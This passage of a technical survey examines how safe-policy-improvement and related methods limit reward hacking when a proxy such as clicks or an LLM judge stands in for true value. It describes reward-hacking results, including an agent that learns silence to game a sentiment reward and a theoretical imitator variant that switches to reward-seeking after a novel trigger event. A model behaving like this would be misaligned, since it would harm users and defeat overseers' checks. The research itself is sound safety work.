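Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the scores of a language model judge as surrogates. To check whether the index carries over to each new policy, they collect a few true labels under that policy and test whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, they refit the index or decline to estimate the policy's value. They tried this on 4,961 prompts and five chatbot policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The index passed for the other policies they checked but failed for the unhelpful one, whose true labels averaged 0.31 lower than predicted.

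With true labels for 5% of cases, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. It cost a fourteenth as much as labelling every case, assuming a true label costs 16 times as much as a judge's score. Uncorrected 95% intervals from the judge's scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. Reweighting answers logged under another policy ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, even with stabilized weights, because the logged answers rarely resembled the new policy's answers.

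An index can pass this check just because there are too few labels. If the differences for "always good" have a standard deviation of 0.5, a check with 100 labels would miss the error of 0.081 more than 60% of the time. A prediction-powered interval handles this better because it widens when there are few labels.

### Limiting departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use outcomes seen under a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The user defines a loss, such as 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance α for its average. For any cap β, the constrained policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

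min( π_new(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) )

where x is the situation. When β is very small, this is the safe policy, and when β is very large, it is the new policy. The method finds β as follows:

1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Estimate the constrained policy's average loss by reweighting the losses recorded under the safe policy. Include one imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight.
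3. Raise the cap until the estimate exceeds α, then use the last cap that passed.

The imaginary case makes the estimate cautious when data are scarce. The theorem guarantees that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. The theorem assumes that the safe policy's average loss is at most α, that the new policy never takes an action the safe policy would never take, and that the situations stay similar. It also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

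In the news service example, suppose readers regret every bait item and no others, and the loss is 1 whenever a reader regrets an item. The tolerance is 5%, and the new policy shows 10% bait and 90% good items. If a log of 1,000 visits contains one bait item, the constrained policy shows about 2.6% bait. With ten bait items in a log of 10,000 visits, it shows about 4.6%. Almost everything else it shows is good, so readers are better off than under the baseline.

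The guarantee holds on average over all the logs the service might have collected. About a third of logs with 10,000 visits contain eight or fewer bait items, and the method then allows more than 5% bait. If a log contains only five bait items, the method allows 8%. A certificate with δ = 0.05 is stricter in this respect, because it limits how often the log leads to a bad policy.

The guarantee also limits harm without promising improvement. A designer could try to get both by defining the loss as the shortfall in true reward and setting α to the baseline's average loss. But the search starts at the baseline, whose estimated loss exceeds α about half the time by chance, and the method then keeps the baseline even if a much better policy is available. Setting α slightly above the baseline's average loss avoids this, and the difference between the two acts like the margin ζ in a certificate.

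Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training examples for three prediction tasks, where it kept violations of a constraint at the 20% target. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the final result, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts. This efficiency gain is useful but provides little evidence about the low rates of harm that matter in medicine.

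A policy can also improve the average while harming many people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. They limit the probability that the policy treats someone who would have been better off untreated. Nobody can directly observe whether treatment made a person worse off, since each person is either treated or not.

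Their solution for yes-or-no outcomes is to count everyone who might have been harmed. This includes treated people with a bad outcome, who might have done well untreated, and untreated people with a good outcome, who might have done badly if treated. A model ranks people by how promising treatment looks for them. For a new person, the method computes

p = (1 + number of possibly harmed people ranked at least as promising) / (1 + number of people in the comparison)

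The method treats the new person only if p is at most α. With 999 people in the comparison and α = 5%, this means that at most 49 possibly harmed people can rank at least as high as the new person. In a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any ranking model. A bad model only reduces the number of people who get a treatment that would help them.

Of the two conformal methods, conformal policy control needs outcomes only from the safe policy, while Jin and Egami's needs outcomes from both treated and untreated people. Jin and Egami's limit on harm, α, is a share of the whole population, including people the policy doesn't treat. If α is 5% and the policy treats 10% of people, up to half of those treated could be harmed.

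### Choices made for unrecorded reasons

True outcomes often come from existing records instead of experiments. Hospital records show who survived, but doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that the records leave out. If they gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, the drug will seem better than it is, and importance sampling can't correct this because the reason wasn't recorded.

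*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by assuming a limit on how much the missing information influenced the choice. The limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which that information could have changed the odds of treatment. If half of the patients with a given record received a drug, Γ = 2 means that each patient's actual probability of receiving it was between a third and two thirds. Γ = 1 means that the missing information had no influence.

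For a given Γ, the paper calculates the worst value the new policy could have and the best value the baseline could have. The new policy is an improvement if its worst value exceeds the baseline's best by more than a margin for sampling error. The theorem includes this margin, although the paper suggests at one point that a favourable estimate is enough. The margin is large. With outcomes between −1 and 1, Γ = 2, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, it is at least 0.95, and reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 900,000 records.

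Comparing one policy's worst case with the other's best case also means that even the baseline can't pass against itself, a weakness that Petrik and colleagues identified in an older test. This is easy to fix when the baseline is the practice that produced the records, because its value is then the average recorded outcome and no worst case is needed.

In simulations where Γ matched the actual strength of the hidden influence, the method improved on a random policy by 0.89 at Γ = 6, compared with 0.18 for a standard method that ignores hidden influences. At Γ = 2, the standard method did slightly better, with 1.30 against 1.12. Hess and colleagues also tested the method on data from a large randomized trial of stroke treatments. They created a hidden influence by removing some patients based on their blood pressure and then deleting the blood pressure column. The method worked best at Γ =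 24, but they could see this only because the original trial was randomized. A hospital with ordinary records would have to choose Γ by judgement.

### Repairing the proxy with preferences

True outcomes can also correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. Each round has three steps:

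1. Train a policy on the corrected proxy.
2. Ask people to compare runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, which can be the baseline.
3. Update the correction to fit all the comparisons so far.

The update changes the proxy little where it already matches people's preferences. When the two conflict, the update tends to lower the reward of the run people liked less, because reward hacking usually involves rewards that are too high.

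By the theorem, if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. If people had preferred some run of the reference policy to a run of the trained policy, the corrected reward would also have to rank the trained policy's run lower. But the trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so none of its runs can rank below a run of the reference policy, and no such preference can exist.

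In the news service, the first policy is "always bait". Readers prefer both ordinary and good items to bait, so the correction lowers bait's reward and the next policy is "always good". Readers never prefer another item to a good one, so the policy stops changing and the theorem applies. If good items were worth only 0.3, readers would prefer ordinary items in the second round, and the service would settle on "always ordinary", which would then be better than the baseline.

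The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people compare every possible pair of runs without error and judge each run by how far its choices fell short of the best ones available. It also assumes that training finds the optimal policy every time. Even then, it doesn't show that the policy eventually stops changing. HC-RLHF at least allows for a limited number of comparisons, but its guarantee covers only the learned cost.

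Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. It beat the reference policy in all four and usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from the true reward with random errors added, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the results are evidence for the method but don't test the theorem. In the glucose task, training longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse, so the repaired reward was still a proxy with errors that further optimization could exploit.

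### When the true label is also a measurement

A survey answer or an expert's rating is still a proxy, though a better one, so every guarantee in this section is about the label. The earlier accounting still applies, with the label in place of the original proxy. If surveys show a gain of 0.18 for "always good", readers are better off as long as the gap between survey answers and actual value grows by less than 0.18. For clicks, the corresponding gap grew by almost 3 under "always bait". A better label still requires an assumption about the gap, but makes that assumption much easier to defend.

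In research on language models, the label often comes from another model. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as their source of truth. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Results like these mostly show how well a cheap judge agrees with an expensive one.

This can make it impossible to tell whether a correction helps. Judges often favour long answers, and correcting for length is meant to offset this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that people rated longer summaries higher in one data set. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. On another data set, the correction lowered agreement with the reference ranking from 58% to 52%. But GPT-4 produced that ranking and also rewards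 detail, so the drop could mean either that longer answers were better or that the judge and GPT-4 shared a bias.

If it takes a year to find out whether readers are better informed, the certificate applies to the readers and articles of a year ago. A surrogate index uses early outcomes to estimate the late one sooner, but this assumes that the relationship between them hasn't changed.

People can also game a true label once something depends on it. Writers whose articles depend on survey results might ask satisfied readers to respond, much as hospitals found ways to meet waiting-time targets. Even without gaming, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the service shows 10% bait and 90% good items. Half the readers of good items answer the survey, but only a tenth of bait readers do. Bait then accounts for about 2% of the answers, and the average answer is 0.64. With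 enough answers, the service would certify an improvement over the baseline's 0.517, although the policy's true return is 0.43.

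## What the baseline must be, and what repeated improvement does to the guarantee

Suppose the news service trusts that flawed survey and adopts the policy with 10% bait and 90% good items. That policy becomes the baseline for the next comparison. A promise that readers will be no worse off than under the baseline then means a true return of at least 0.43, instead of at least 0.517.

### A floor as low as the baseline

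Requiring a certificate based on clicks would even prevent the repair. "Always ordinary" is worth 0.5 to readers, compared with 0.43 for the new baseline, but it gets only 0.5 clicks per visit, compared with 0.82, so any sound test of clicks would reject it. A designer can face the same problem with real logs. Twitter's logs from early 2023, for example, came from a ranking that the platform had already optimized for engagement.

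A bad baseline also weakens methods that penalize distance from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that such a penalty leads to a nearly optimal true return only if the baseline or the proxy is already good. A strong penalty keeps the policy near the bad baseline, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

Sometimes no intermediate penalty strength works either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. Each run produces a safe policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. A policy's score is its return under the flawed reward minus λ times its distance from the safe policy, where λ is the penalty strength. In many cases, no λ gave the policy trained on the true reward the highest score.

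The same test is easy to do by hand for the news service. With √χ² as the distance, any λ between 0.007 and 0.089 ranks "always good" above both the original baseline and "always bait". But if the baseline showed bait more often than good items, no λ would rank "always good" above "always bait", because "always bait" would have the higher click rate and be closer to the baseline.

A baseline can also lose value even if its policy doesn't change. If other sites start offering the same ordinary news and its value to readers drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the original baseline's true return falls to 0.34. A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline then ensures a true return of only 0.34.

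Laroche and colleagues note that high-confidence policy improvement needs a figure for the baseline's performance. If that figure is old, a policy worse than the baseline can pass. Suppose an election raises every click rate by 0.1. "Always ordinary" now gets 0.6 clicks per visit and passes last year's threshold of 0.53, although the baseline would now get 0.63.

### When only a record of the baseline exists

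So far, "baseline" has mostly meant a policy that ran and whose action probabilities the designer knows. It can also mean the latest policy in a series of updates, or a model fitted to the recorded behaviour of a policy whose probabilities are unknown. A hospital, for example, usually knows what its doctors did but not how likely they were to do something else.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the baseline by counting how often each action occurs in each state of the log. They proved that SPIBB still gives a certificate against the real baseline, but with an additional margin of

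(2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of recorded runs. The chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, and then the estimated baseline with the real one.

No setting of the algorithm can remove the additional margin. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues point out, a designer could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. For the news service, with 10,000 visits and δ′ = 0.05, the additional margin is 0.065 clicks per visit. For the five-by-five grid from the SPIBB experiments, reducing the additional margin to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs.

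They also tested the method in the simulated helicopter task, on 1,000 logs of each size. The imitation in this table is a neural network trained to predict the real baseline's actions.

| Baseline given to SPIBB | Steps in log | Return of that baseline | Return after SPIBB | Results better than the real baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 3,000 | 2.27 | 2.85 | 93% |
| Imitation | 3,000 | 1.47 | 2.29 | 58% |
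| Real policy | 10,000 | 2.27 | 3.34 | 99% |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 1.88 | 2.97 | 97% |

With the shorter logs, SPIBB copies the imitation where data are thin, and the imitation scores about a third lower than the real baseline. SPIBB roughly makes up for this loss on average, but 42% of its results are no better than the real baseline. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, the estimated baseline did no such damage, and average results were slightly better than with the real one. All these returns use the reward the researchers specified, so they show how much an imperfect copy affects the recorded score.

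### Staying close to an imitation of trusted people

Training a language model usually involves imitation too, since pretraining fits the model to text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then maximizes a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from that model. This penalty was the most popular safeguard against overoptimization as of 2026, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the people the model imitates.

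Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Fitting a model to trusted people makes it assign reasonable probability to what they do, but doesn't stop it from assigning some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the news service's editors never show bait, but a model of their choices gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that shows bait 2% of the time and otherwise follows the model has a KL divergence of only 0.04 from the model, but an infinite divergence from the editors.

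The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted people and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, then seeks the agent's reward. The recorded behaviour fits both equally well, and the variant's program is longer only by the instructions for the switch. If these took 20 bits, the variants together would keep at least about a millionth of the weight. An agent could then wait for the event and seek its reward from then on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of no more than about 14, however long it ran. More data barely helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

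Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's, and another program set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, and staying silent after that added almost nothing to the KL divergence. A penalty that looks small per word can therefore permit a complete change of behaviour.

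With a budget of 10, the agent was moderately successful at moving towards silence. That budget allows behaviour the model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent like this even that often. GPT-3.5 preferred unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the budget-10 agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the budget-20 agent's in 89%.

The experiment supports the claim that a modest budget can shift an imitator towards simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems they used were too weak for that, and that the idealized imitator is unrealistic.

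Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people assigns it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least its divergence from the trusted people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

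On a LessWrong forum post also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another suggested that if people can extrapolate a reward to new situations, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards may extend further, since someone could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it looked like nothing they would do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the criticism, since they expect their remedy to limit how far a system can surpass people. Neither argument helps if the trusted people themselves serve readers badly.

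### Errors that add up over rounds

Few services update their policy only once. SPIBB's theorem covers a single update from a single log, and Simão and colleagues leave sequences of updates to future work. High-confidence policy improvement allows repeated updates. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to min(1, kδ) in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

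With δ = 0.05, the limit on the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after ten rounds. If the rounds were independent, the chance would be at most 40%, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure applies. Testing each of the ten rounds at δ = 0.005 brings the limit back to 5%, and under Hoeffding's inequality this takes only about 77% more data per round.

Margins also add up, so if each certificate allows a loss of 0.02 relative to the previous policy, ten valid certificates allow a total loss of 0.2. Pooling the logs from all rounds removes SPIBB's incidental protection against bait, since ten logs of 10,000 visits together contain about 100 bait items.

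The correlation between proxy and true reward can change even more abruptly. From a short log, SPIBB produced a policy with 99.9% good items and 0.1% bait. This raised the true return from 0.517 to 0.697, and the correlation bound would have guaranteed a gain of at least 0.064 in advance. But once this policy becomes the baseline, the correlation drops from 0.46 to −1.

The items and the readers are the same as before. The positive correlation came from the contrast between ordinary and good items, and there are no ordinary items left. The only remaining contrast is between good items and bait, which gets more clicks but is worth less. If the service had kept 10% ordinary items along with 89.9% good ones, the correlation would have been 0.51.

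A service that kept assuming a correlation of 0.46 would approve "always bait", even though readers would lose 2.70. The policy's standardized proxy gain G over the new baseline is 31.6, and the bound deducts only 28.0, so it appears to guarantee an improvement. The bound still rejects the policy when the gain is measured from the original baseline. Rechecking the correlation would take many labels, because a sample that contains only good items has no variation, so a correlation can't be calculated from it.

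### A baseline that moves with every update

Some training methods reset the baseline on purpose. *Deep SPI* trains an agent while it acts, and measures each update against the current policy. The new probability of every action must lie between 2 − C and C times the old one, for some C between 1 and 2. The paper proves that the return then never falls and converges to the best possible value, given exact calculations and a finite number of states and actions.

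When the agent plans in a learned model of the environment, the guarantee has a margin that depends on the model's errors, and C must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, each update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its current value, but the probability can still go from 0.1% to 10% in about 460 updates.

These theorems use the reward the environment supplies. The margin includes the model's error in predicting that reward, but not any difference between the reward and what people want. In tests on 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat the standard methods it was compared with. The agent optimized the same score that the researchers used to measure performance, so the tests don't show how the algorithm performs with a faulty proxy.

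In language-model training, the corresponding step is a reference reset. The KL penalty at first measures distance from the original model, and after each reset it measures distance from the latest policy. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem that shows why resets can help. The original model gives a best answer at least one time in six, but training with a fixed reference first makes such answers exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent most of the improvement. With resets, each round can have a strong penalty because the next round starts from the policy the last one produced.

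If training solves every round exactly, the policy after t resets is proportional to

original probability × e^(tηR)

where R is the training reward and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. Twenty resets therefore lead to the same policy as a single round with a penalty one twentieth as strong. "Best answer" here means the answer with the highest training reward, and the theorems say how fast training reaches it. For a news service that trains on clicks, the best answer is bait. With η = 1, the formula gives:

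| Resets | Share of bait | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.530 | 0.517 |
| 6 | 1.3% | 0.625 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.721 | 0.509 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.866 | −0.249 |

A very small step of this kind changes the true return in proportion to the covariance between clicks and value under the current policy. The covariance turns negative shortly after the sixth reset, and from then on every improvement in clicks harms readers.

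Clicks rise in every round, so all twenty rounds would pass a test of clicks, whether the baseline was the previous policy or the original one. The choice of baseline matters once the service also uses the correlation. With the original policy as the baseline and the correct correlation of 0.46, the bound guarantees an improvement for the first nine rounds but not for the tenth, which is when readers become worse off than at the start. The bound is unusually precise here because there are only three kinds of item. With the previous policy as the baseline and the same 0.46 carried forward, every round passes.

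Actual training doesn't solve each round exactly, and the path it takes can matter. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for the truth. The figures measure how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

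| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried weaker penalties with a fixed reference. None matched the resets, although in theory both methods lead to the same optimum. They argue that long training between resets settles in flat regions, where small changes to the model barely affect the proxy score, and that the proxy is more accurate there. Measurements during training fit this explanation, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could also be inaccurate in some flat regions. On a second data set, of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for the other two.

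These results are good evidence that resets can improve the true score for a while, but they don't guarantee a minimum score. To establish one, the news service could keep showing the original baseline to a small random group of readers and survey them alongside readers of the latest policy. Every round would require about 830 new answers per policy, the number from the earlier example. The comparison would also show how well the original baseline performs under current conditions, but some readers would get a policy that may be much worse than the latest one.
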